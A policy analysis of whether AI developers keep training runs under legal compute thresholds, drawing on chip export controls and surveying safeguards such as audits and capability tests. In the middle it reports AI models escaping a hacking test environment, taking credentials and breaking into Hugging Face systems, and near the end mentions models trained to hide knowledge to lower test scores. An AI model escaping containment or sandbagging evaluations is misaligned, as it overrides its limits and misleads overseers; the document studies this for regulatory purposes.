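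In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much faster chip, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. BIS carried this out the next month in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now considers each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

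Figures in Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board* give the H200 a TPP of 15,840 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The rule's other example, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1% under the limit. AMD launched that chip in 2024, before BIS set the limit to fit it, so the narrow gap is not evidence of bunching.

BIS also made it harder to design a chip for the new limits. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the applicant must explain any change in its specifications since launch. An independent US laboratory must test samples of every shipment, so BIS no longer relies on the manufacturer's published specifications. Shipments to China can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, so a chip made only for China, as the A800 was, couldn't be shipped there at all.

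These conditions give officials much more discretion than a fixed limit does. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity of the chips had reached China, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. China also controls imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, and that both companies must keep most of their permitted purchases outside the mainland.

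Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which needs no redesign at all. BIS knew about this in 2023 and asked for comments on further rules. It acted in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides companies based in China, or in certain other countries, with more than 12 million TPP in total. For H200s, the limit works out at

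12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 757 chips

If 757 H200s ran for a year at 40% of their peak speed, they would do about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, nearly enough to train a model at the EU's 10^25 threshold. BIS adds up the chips in linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading chips over several connected sites. Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS would count the sites together.

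### Is a training run like a chip?

Nvidia's response shows that a company will design AI products to stay within a numerical limit, but chips differ from training runs in ways that affect both a company's motive for doing this and its means.

A chip has a fixed specification that buyers need to know. Anyone can multiply the A800's 312 teraflops by 16 bits, and a laboratory can test the chip's performance, so Nvidia could not have hidden the A800's purpose. Training compute can't be measured from a finished model in this way, so a developer that designed a model to stay under 10^26 operations would be much harder to identify.

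Nvidia could also make the A800 by slowing part of its existing A100 chip, which it could keep selling elsewhere. A developer whose finished model exceeds the training-compute threshold would have to release an earlier saved copy or pay for a second, smaller run.

Nvidia had far more to gain from staying under the limit than an AI developer is likely to have. Mainland China provided 26% of the company's revenue in its 2022 financial year, according to TechNode's *GPU giant Nvidia offers A800 for Chinese clients* (2022). Nvidia estimated that about $400 million of chip sales were at risk in a single quarter. At that rate, if half of the sales were profit, it stood to lose $800 million a year, 80 times the $10 million compliance cost assumed earlier for an AI developer. By the square-root formula, a firm with the same profit curve would move about nine times as far to avoid the larger loss.

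The difference is so large because the export limit worked as a sales ban. A developer that crosses a compute line can still sell its model after doing the required testing and paperwork. Nvidia's 85% cut to a chip's processing speed is therefore weak evidence of whether a developer would cut 20% of a training run to avoid an audit. The RTX 4090D is a better comparison, since Nvidia cut about a tenth of its cores when it would otherwise have had to file a notification. But that notification could have led to a refusal, and an AI developer's report to California can't.

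The chip rules are most useful as a precedent for how quickly companies and regulators respond. Nvidia had a replacement ready about a month after the 2022 rule and planned to launch another a month after the 2023 rule. BIS took eleven months to restrict the A800 after Nvidia confirmed the chip, and about three years to act on rented chips. Both responses were quick compared with the 31 years that heavy SUVs stayed outside US fuel-economy standards. BIS can put an export rule into force without first asking for public comment, whereas California, New York and Illinois wrote the 10^26 threshold into statute. A developer that found a gap in one of those laws might therefore have longer to use it than Nvidia had with the A800.

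## Have developers kept models under the line on purpose?

Nvidia said it made the A800 chip to satisfy a US export limit. As of early December 2026, there is no documented case of an AI developer saying it sized a training run to stay under a legal threshold. But at least one leading company has trained most of its recent models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws.

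### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that outsiders tend to overestimate how much computation Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). In an article for Anthropic published the same day, Kaplan wrote that many took "considerably less", as quoted by backslashN.

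McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement in capability to better algorithms. He also wrote that AI systems are starting to do more of the research that produces those algorithms. Progress could therefore speed up even if training runs hardly grow.

This fits estimates of how fast training methods improve. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that would have taken 3 × 10^26 operations in 2025 takes 10^26 in 2026. If it becomes ten times as efficient, the model takes 3 × 10^25. A developer could therefore end up below a fixed threshold within a year without trying to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who also thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

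Gaming is a weaker explanation. In the notch model, a company that trims its training runs to avoid a threshold stops just below it, perhaps leaving 10 or 15% for later training, because it gains nothing by using much less compute. Anthropic also had little to avoid, because any model above 10^25 operations already faces the EU's heavier duties, and one model above 10^26 is enough to trigger most of California's. Since June, the company has also asked lawmakers for a lower threshold of 10^25, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Asking commits Anthropic to nothing until lawmakers agree, but it would be an odd request from a company that had sized its models to avoid regulation.

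McCandlish's account does flatter his employer. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, while admitting that he can't see their figures.

### How far below the line?

McCandlish gave no figure for any single model and did not explain how Anthropic counts computation. He later clarified that the totals include post-training, according to backslashN. It is still unclear whether they include abandoned runs or the computation used to produce synthetic data, and how Anthropic treats operations on 8-bit numbers. "Most" is also vague, since it could mean as few as five models if Anthropic released nine.

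Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on the forum LessWrong, thinks the statement allows for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, to have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov thinks some of the smaller Opus models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8, are below the line.

These are guesses, and Nesov had to revise them after the disclosure. Many current models use only some of their parameters, the active ones, to process each token, so the N in C = 6ND counts only those. Nesov had assumed that the Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each one:

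6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

The new guess is about 450 billion active parameters with 60 tokens each:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

So a short statement from Anthropic moved a detailed outside estimate from three times the line to about three-quarters of it.

Nesov also suggests that some of Opus 4.8's ability may come from distilling Mythos. If so, its compute total would be low partly because the count leaves out the larger model's training. Distillation saves money, so Anthropic would have had a reason to use it even without any law, though the omission might look like a loophole.

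### The Hugging Face hack

McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^26 operations lets capable models escape the rules, citing a July 2026 incident as an example. According to a California State Assembly analysis, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two advanced models with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy that connected their test environment to the internet, and got out. They inferred that the test answers might be stored at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They then combined several weaknesses, obtained credentials, took over outside computers and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

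OpenAI itself disclosed the hack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident triggered none of California's disclosure rules. State officials said it did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI.

McCandlish blames the compute line for this. But that line is only one of the conditions for a report. A developer must also have had a "critical safety incident", and SB 53 recognises four kinds:

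| Kind of incident | Does the hack fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, or steals or alters them, and this leads to death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk causes actual harm | No, since that means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or injury | The models escaped, but there are no known injuries |
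| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last kind, deception, excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test was meant to provoke hacking, not deception, so the exclusion may not apply. But finding a flaw in a proxy isn't obviously deception. Officials could reasonably have decided that the hack fit none of the four kinds, however much computation OpenAI had used to train the models.

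Later proposals also suggest that compute was not the only gap. OpenAI asked California to cover conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information, and its proposal did not mention injury. It also asked for the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. GovAI recommends adding near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

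*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed an earlier bill, SB 1047, instead. That bill had the same main compute line of 10^26 but, unlike SB 53, required reports of incidents that only raised the risk of critical harm. If Wiener is right that it would have worked better here, the obstacle was the definition of harm. This is weak evidence, because Wiener may not have known how much computation the models took to train.

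The state's own recommendations address both possible gaps. The governor convened a panel after several attacks by AI agents on governments, banks and companies (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). In November the panel proposed wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

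The injury requirement was therefore probably enough to exclude the hack. The compute line may have excluded it too, if both models were below 10^26, but AI companies usually keep their models' training compute secret. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, which would make sense if the models were above the EU's line of 10^25, though companies can also notify regulators voluntarily. Even with a lower compute line, California would not have required a report unless lawmakers had also widened the definition of an incident.

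If the two models were below 10^26, compute was a poor proxy for what they could do. The hack would be a case of gaming only if OpenAI also chose the models' size because of the law, and nothing above shows that it did.

### What would distinguish gaming from efficiency

Internal documents would be the best evidence of intent. Suppose a developer planned to train a model on 20 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If it cut the data to 16.5 trillion tokens after its lawyers pointed out the 10^26 threshold, bringing the total to 0.99 × 10^26, the motive would be fairly clear. Researchers have little evidence of this kind even for the Ford F-150.

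Litigation might bring such documents out. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*), and the state then sued the company in November 2026 (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). But the suit concerns the safeguards that failed to prevent the Hugging Face hack, so the state's lawyers may never ask how OpenAI decided on the size of its models.

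A change in training compute after a law passed would also be informative, and the release dates of the largest models look suspicious at first. The three models that Epoch AI had placed above 10^26 operations by May 2026 all came out between February and July 2025, when no American rule used that threshold. President Trump had revoked the Biden order in January 2025, and SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026.

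This could have innocent explanations. Large runs take months, so xAI and OpenAI probably did much of the training for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 in 2024, while the Biden order still applied. Epoch AI may also be missing later models above the line, because developers publish so little. McCandlish's use of "most" suggests that Anthropic released at least one such model in 2026.

GPT-5 is another possible case. Epoch AI estimates that it took less training compute than GPT-4.5, and a developer avoiding a threshold might produce such a drop between flagship models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the month before California's governor signed SB 53, though the company may have expected the bill to pass. It could equally have chosen a smaller model with more post-training for purely technical reasons.

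OpenAI's models improved faster after SB 53 took effect, whereas one would expect slower improvement, other things being equal, if the company had shrunk its training runs at that point. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity, a measure of pre-training loss. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This does not rule out smaller runs, because better methods could have hidden their effect.

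Researchers could also compare developers that a law covers with developers it doesn't, as Sallee and Slemrod did with taxed cars and exempt trucks, but developers that are otherwise alike are hard to find. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's line. Export controls limited the chips it could buy, so its total is weak evidence of how it would respond to a law on training compute. Comparing companies just above and below $500 million in revenue, where California's heavier duties begin, would be cleaner in principle, but few companies of that size can afford a training run near 10^26 operations.

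### Why a bunching test does not work yet

Economists would normally look for a cluster of models just under each line. Public estimates show no clear cluster at 10^25 or 10^26, but they probably wouldn't show one even if developers were gaming both lines.

One problem is the small number of models. Suppose the fifteen or so that Epoch AI tracked between 10^25 and 10^26 fall evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, which gives equal space to each doubling of compute. The expected number between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26 is then

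15 × log₁₀(10/9) ≈ 0.7

Chance alone would put at least two models just under the line about 15% of the time, so finding a pair there would not show that developers kept them there on purpose. By the earlier calculation for vehicles, a researcher needs about 30 products near a line to detect even a three-to-one split between its two sides. Assuming the same even spread, 30 models would fall within 10% of a compute line only if there were about 340 in every tenfold range of compute.

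Secrecy makes the problem worse, since most of the totals are outside estimates. Nesov's two guesses for the Opus 4 models differ by a factor of four. With errors that large in either direction, a model that took 9.9 × 10^25 operations could appear anywhere from about 2.5 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26, which would hide a real cluster just under the line. Even official EU figures would blur the cluster somewhat, because the Commission accepts methods accurate to within 30%.

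One exact total could be more useful than many rough ones. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a developer sized its model to stay under 10^26. If it did, assume an even chance that the total is within 2% of the line. If it ignored the line, and its runs fall evenly between 10^25 and 10^26 on the logarithmic scale, the chance is about 0.9%. An exact total of 9.9 × 10^25 would then raise the 10% to

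(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.009) ≈ 86%

Learning only that the total was below 10^26 would leave the probability at 10%, because under these assumptions the model would be below the line either way. The probabilities are invented, but they show why McCandlish's statement does little to settle the question and why a figure for each model would help.

Even an exact compute total just under 10^26 would not by itself show that a developer was avoiding the threshold. Because 10^26 is a round number, a research team might choose it as a budget for the same reason that lawmakers chose it as a threshold. A team with that budget should end up slightly over the threshold about as often as slightly under it, so a round budget would be a much less likely explanation if several models from one company all fell just under.

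### No developer has given a threshold as its reason

No known public statement, leaked document or court filing shows that a developer chose the size of a training run because of a legal threshold, at either 10^25 or 10^26 operations. This is weaker evidence that developers haven't done so than a similar lack of records would be for truck makers. Mack advertises that its MD6 needs no commercial licence because buyers care about that. Customers gain nothing from knowing that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations, so a developer that had trimmed a run would have no reason to mention it.

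Anthropic expects other kinds of limit to change what developers do. According to Lorica, it warns that companies facing a cap on pre-training could use the time to find better ways to train models. Nobody has adopted such a cap, so this forecast shows only that people in the industry take such responses seriously.

Developers are more likely to have limited a training run to stay under the 10^25 threshold than the 10^26 one, because compliance is a larger share of a run's cost at 10^25. The medium-sized companies that train models of that size also attract less attention than Anthropic or OpenAI, but so far there is no evidence that any of them has reduced a run's compute to avoid the threshold.

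The closest thing to a training decision made for policy reasons is a delay. According to Nesov, Anthropic has postponed a large pre-training run until January 2027 as a voluntary step towards slower AI development. Nesov guesses that the run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, 15 times the American line. If that is even roughly right, Anthropic is not trying to keep its largest models below the line.

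## Which safeguards against gaming can compute rules use?

Nobody has caught a developer shrinking a training run to stay under a legal compute threshold, but lawmakers can make doing so less worthwhile in advance. They can check developers' figures, change what happens at the threshold, or cover some models and companies on grounds other than compute. The table ranks the main options by how much evidence there is, from any field, that they work.

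| Safeguard | Where AI laws or proposals use it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Records from third parties | SB 1047, vetoed | Works in income tax |
| Auditors the company doesn't choose | Anthropic's 2026 framework | Worked in a pollution experiment |
| Rules against splitting | New York and Illinois, in part | Long used for bank deposits and mergers, with mixed results |
| Several small steps | EU and California, in part | In law, with mixed results for vehicles |
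| Designating models below the line | EU | In law, untested for AI |
| Updating the line | EU and California | In law, untested for AI |
| Covering companies by size | The three US state laws, alongside compute | In law, untested for AI |
| A lower American line | Anthropic's 2026 framework | Only proposed |
| Capability tests as a trigger | Proposed alongside compute lines | Only proposed |

### Records from chip providers

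In the EU and the three American states, developers count their own operations. Income tax illustrates the risk of self-reporting. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that people misreport about 1% of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, and about 55% of income that nobody else reports. Employers' reports probably don't explain the whole difference, since people who want to cheat may seek out cash work.

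Companies that rent out chips could fill the employer's role for training compute. A draft of California's SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to have written procedures for customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. CSIS points out that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on developers.

Runs of this size are hard to overlook. If chips run at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 of them:

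10^26 ÷ (0.40 × 10^15 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000

But a rental record gives only an upper limit on training compute. A customer with 40,000 such chips could do 1.24 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If it spent a fifth of that on abandoned experiments and answering users' questions, the finished model would have taken just under 10^26. Officials could therefore use the record to decide which companies to question, but not to establish which had crossed the threshold. One provider's record would also miss some or all of the training if a developer rented from one company for pre-training and another for reinforcement learning, or owned its chips.

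Such records are most useful when the strongest models need the most chips. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) says governments could see which companies were scaling up pre-training because it required so much scarce computing power and energy. backslashN worries that this no longer holds. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models took no more than 10^26 operations, monitoring only the largest clusters could miss dangerous models. To catch runs of 10^25 operations, chip providers would have to watch for customers with about 3,200 chips.

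### Auditors the company doesn't choose

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a common fund. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment also included repeat checks on the auditors' work, so random assignment may not explain all of the improvement.

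Anthropic (2026) made a similar suggestion in a policy framework it published in June. It warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluators. It suggested that government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers in high-stakes cases.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) contrasts it with the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill with standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in the article, expects auditors under Anthropic's draft to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill's wording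 on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

Even an honest evaluator might not be able to check a compute total. Anthropic's framework would give evaluators unredacted risk reports and access to the developer's strongest models, but these may not show how many operations the training took. The framework would also bar evaluators from disclosing a model's size or cost, which outsiders could use to estimate its compute. An evaluator embedded in the company during a training run could compare the reported total with chip records and training logs. A law could then let the evaluator publish only whether the model was over the threshold, so competitors would learn very little.

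California may be heading towards continuous checks of this kind. In November 2026 the Governor released recommendations for independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. The state has also passed laws that create a framework for verification organisations and a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence.

Checking compute takes staff time at both companies and agencies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect that if companies have a reason to stay just below a threshold, regulators will feel they have to investigate training practices, with no matching gain in safety. This is a fair objection to auditing every model, but it is weaker if officials use chip records to identify the few developers near the threshold.

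### Rules against splitting

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer's transactions on the same day count together. Since 1986 it has been a crime to split a deposit to avoid the report, even if the money comes from a lawful source. The offence depends on purpose, so a shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 because the shop took in $9,000 has done nothing wrong. Tax officials still seized money from some small businesses with lawful income, and Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

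US merger law has a similar rule. Companies must notify the authorities before a merger above a certain size. If they structure a deal to avoid notifying them, the Federal Trade Commission disregards the structure and looks at the deal's substance. The rule dates from the 1970s but has not ended such avoidance. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) describes research suggesting that firms can manipulate deals to avoid scrutiny.

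A change in 2001 shows how much notification matters. Congress raised the merger notification threshold from $10 million to $50 million, according to the American Economic Association. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compared the newly exempt mergers with larger ones that still required notice. Investigations of the exempt mergers fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Because the threshold had moved above these deals, companies didn't have to shrink them to avoid notification. The study therefore measures how companies respond when officials stop checking their mergers, but not how many companies shrink deals to stay below a threshold.

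Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) objects that a rise in mergers between competitors does not prove that customers were worse off. Wollmann later studied purchases of US kidney dialysis clinics between 1996 and 2017, and argues in *How to Get Away with Merger* that small mergers can do substantial harm in industries divided into many separate markets.

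The merger evidence is relevant to AI because American AI laws mostly require disclosure, as merger notification does. Notification gives officials a warning and some time to look into a merger, but it does not affect whether the merger is legal. Wollmann's results suggest that removing even a duty like that can change what companies do.

An AI law could count several training runs as one if a developer split them to stay under a compute threshold. New York and Illinois partly do this by treating companies that act in concert as one person. But such a rule wouldn't affect a developer that keeps a single run just under the threshold, at 9.9 × 10^25 operations.

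Distilled models are a harder case. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) suggest deciding separately for each legal duty how to treat them. One set of paperwork could cover a group of similar models, but rules meant to prevent a specific danger may need to apply to the distilled versions too.

### Several small steps

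Developers have less reason to avoid a threshold if crossing it adds fewer duties. The EU has separate thresholds at 10^23 and 10^25 operations, and California reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Arnold and Bernardo recommend more tiers like these. They also suggest letting developers apply for exemptions later, for example if a model has not added to a particular risk after months of use.

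In the earlier example, halving a run cost a developer $100 million, compliance cost $10 million, and the developer would shrink any planned run of up to 1.25 times the line. Suppose lawmakers spread the same duties over four lines, each of which adds $2.5 million. The largest run worth shrinking at each line is then

e^√(2.5 ÷ 208) ≈ 1.12 times the line

Each range in which trimming is worthwhile is half as wide on a logarithmic scale, but there are four such ranges instead of one. If planned runs are spread evenly, about twice as many developers will trim. Each will lose about $0.8 million on average instead of $3.3 million, so the total loss halves.

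A requirement that rose smoothly with compute would leave no threshold to game. That could work for a fee or for hours of outside testing, but not for a duty that can't be scaled, such as publishing a safety framework. It would also give every developer a small reason to understate its compute, much as the footprint curve gives almost every carmaker a small reason to build bigger cars.

### Designating models below the line

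Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above that threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, compute, benchmark results and number of users. The developer can ask for a new assessment after six months.

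This power weakens the motive for gaming even if the Commission doesn't always use it. If a developer that shrinks its training run to stay under the threshold still has a 50% chance of designation, its expected saving falls from $10 million to $5 million. The largest run worth shrinking then drops from 1.25 to 1.17 times the threshold, or to 1.07 times if the chance is 90%.

Under Annex XIII, the Commission also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. A developer could stay below that number by turning customers away, but few would give up sales to avoid paperwork.

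The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet. The nearest precedent in American finance is discouraging. After the 2008 crisis, Congress allowed a council of regulators to put individual non-bank companies under stricter supervision. The council designated four, including the insurers AIG and MetLife. MetLife overturned its designation in court in 2016, and the council had released the other three by the end of 2018. One of them, GE Capital, had first sold most of its business, which may have been what the regulators wanted.

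Discretion can also be slow. The US government took sixteen months after warning chip makers to halt exports of the H20 chip. Designation therefore probably works best as a threat against the occasional unusual model. If many capable models fell below 10^25, the Commission would probably do better to change the threshold.

### Updating the line

Article 51 also lets the Commission change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The European Parliament or the Council normally has three months to block such an act.

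California's procedure is weaker. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes. It must consider outside verification, how simple the test is, and whether a company could tell before training that the law would cover it. It must also align with any federal definition that fits the law's purpose. According to the California State Assembly, lawmakers considered letting the attorney general adjust SB 53's definitions by regulation but removed that power. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year.

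Arnold and Bernardo see three obstacles to updating a compute threshold: companies fear surprises, lawmakers fear that an agency will stretch its powers, and agencies may lack expertise. They recommend a fixed timetable, enough staff, and a clause that limits what an update can do. For example, a law could allow updates to cover only the most advanced models in some field, or models that materially increase a named risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses another obstacle for federal agencies. American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute as they once did, so an update would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if Congress had expressly given the agency the power to change the threshold.

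Moving a threshold doesn't stop developers from gaming the new one, as carmakers did with American vans and SUVs rated at 8,600 pounds. But it makes gaming easier to detect if the products clustered at the old threshold move to the new one, as vehicles did in Japan.

It is less obvious which way the line should go. If lawmakers want to cover models above a fixed level of capability, they have to lower it as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could do with 10^25 operations what once took 10^26 after

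ln(10) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 2.1 years

If efficiency grows tenfold, this takes one year. But if the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, lawmakers who want to cover only the leading models would have to raise the threshold from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 operations in two years.

### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic's June framework would lower the American compute threshold to 10^25 operations. It would apply to developers that train models above that threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic also wants a government agency to review these criteria at least once a year.

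David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, thinks the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is far too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the objection that this is about a hundredth of the compute leading models use. Sacks argues that smaller firms would have to pay to comply with rules written for more advanced systems, a cost their richer competitors could easily absorb. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as writing in October that Anthropic's draft bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

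Under the June framework, a start-up has no duties, however much compute it uses, until it also reaches one of the two financial thresholds. If the bill keeps that test, it will cover far fewer companies than Sacks suggests. Sacks would be right about a compute threshold alone. If computing keeps getting cheaper at the rate Heim and Koessler reported, a training run of 10^25 operations will cost about $1 million in 2030, which many start-ups could afford.

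Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models casts doubt on 10^27 as a typical figure for leading models. But McCandlish's defence of the lower threshold, that it would affect Anthropic more than most other developers, doesn't address Sacks's point about competition. Even if the rule covers more of Anthropic's models, a company of that size can afford compliance much more easily than a small one.

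The lower line would make gaming much less attractive to the largest developers. In the notch example, a developer that planned to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations would lose $7.7 million by shrinking the run to 0.99 × 10^26, but about $1.3 billion by shrinking it to 0.99 × 10^25. Developers with planned runs just above 10^25 would have a new reason to shrink them, but most of these developers are probably too small to meet either money test. Few companies would be close to both the compute line and a money test at once.

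### Covering the company

Rules could use tests other than compute. The law firm Cravath (2026) lists several, such as revenue, number of users and benchmark results. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that laws apply to large AI companies rather than to particular models. The test could be a company's annual spending on AI research or on computing.

Their main example is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that improved through reinforcement learning and more computing time on each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly took too little training compute for SB 1047 to have covered it. A company test would cover both models, as well as work that doesn't belong to any one model, such as protecting secret training methods or watching for sabotage by employees.

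A company test also avoids some awkward questions about counting. Suppose a model above the compute threshold discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses it to train a small but powerful model. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the small model should count as covered because of where its design came from. They also ask what training compute would mean for a model that keeps learning while people use it.

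But companies can game thresholds based on their own size. In France, where many labour duties begin at 50 employees, an unusual number of firms have 49. Revenue is harder to hold down. A company with a 50% profit margin would give up at most $20 million in revenue to save $10 million in compliance costs, and a growing company would soon cross the threshold anyway. Still, SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company heading for $510 million might gain a year by pushing some sales from December into January.

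Research spending is easier to game, because a company can easily relabel engineers as product support. "AI-derived revenue", the term in Anthropic's framework, would also cause arguments. If a search engine uses AI to rank its results, it is unclear how much of its advertising income comes from AI. There is also no obvious place to set the threshold. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, gave $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending, as examples.

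A small company could also build a dangerous model. In its findings for *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that this may require another law. For now, Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute, used with other tests, to company size, because they think compute best combines measurability with a link to risk.

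A company can escape the heavier duties in the three state laws by getting under either the compute threshold or the revenue threshold. If exceeding one threshold were enough to trigger those duties, a company would have to get under both to escape them, which is much harder. But the laws would then also cover start-ups with large models and large companies with small ones.

California has not decided whom its AI rules should cover. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, lists the choice of companies among the early decisions that will shape the state's approach for years. The recommendations the governor released eight days later call for baseline standards for "all AI companies". If that includes every company, the baseline would have no size threshold to game, but Sacks's objection about small firms would be much stronger. The same announcement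 describes independent oversight of "powerful AI models", so the state would still have to define which models are powerful.

### Testing what a model can do

Arnold and Bernardo recommend pairing compute thresholds with tests of a model's capabilities, which are closer to the risks lawmakers care about. A distilled model that can help someone write harmful software should score highly on a good test even if its training took very little compute. Anthropic's framework also suggests a capability threshold may make sense later, if dangerous models need less compute.

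Developers have more control over a test score than over a compute total. They can train a model to fail a particular test, as Heim and Koessler warned, or they can simply choose favourable test conditions. If a model solves a hacking task 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

A developer that wanted a low score would give its model one attempt and little time to think. Manufacturers could exploit Europe's old fuel test in a similar way, by taping over the seams of a test car. A rule would have to specify the number of attempts, the thinking time and the tools the model can use, and officials would have to revise these requirements as models change.

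Some attempts to lower a score would be welcome. A developer that removes detailed material on dangerous viruses from its training data may get under a biology threshold with a less dangerous model. Training the model to hide what it knows could produce the same score while leaving the knowledge in place.

Timing is another difficulty, because a developer knows its planned compute before training starts but can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess, and that experts still disagree about which ones matter. Kaplan notes that pre-training loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. This forecast would give an earlier warning, but it leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds.

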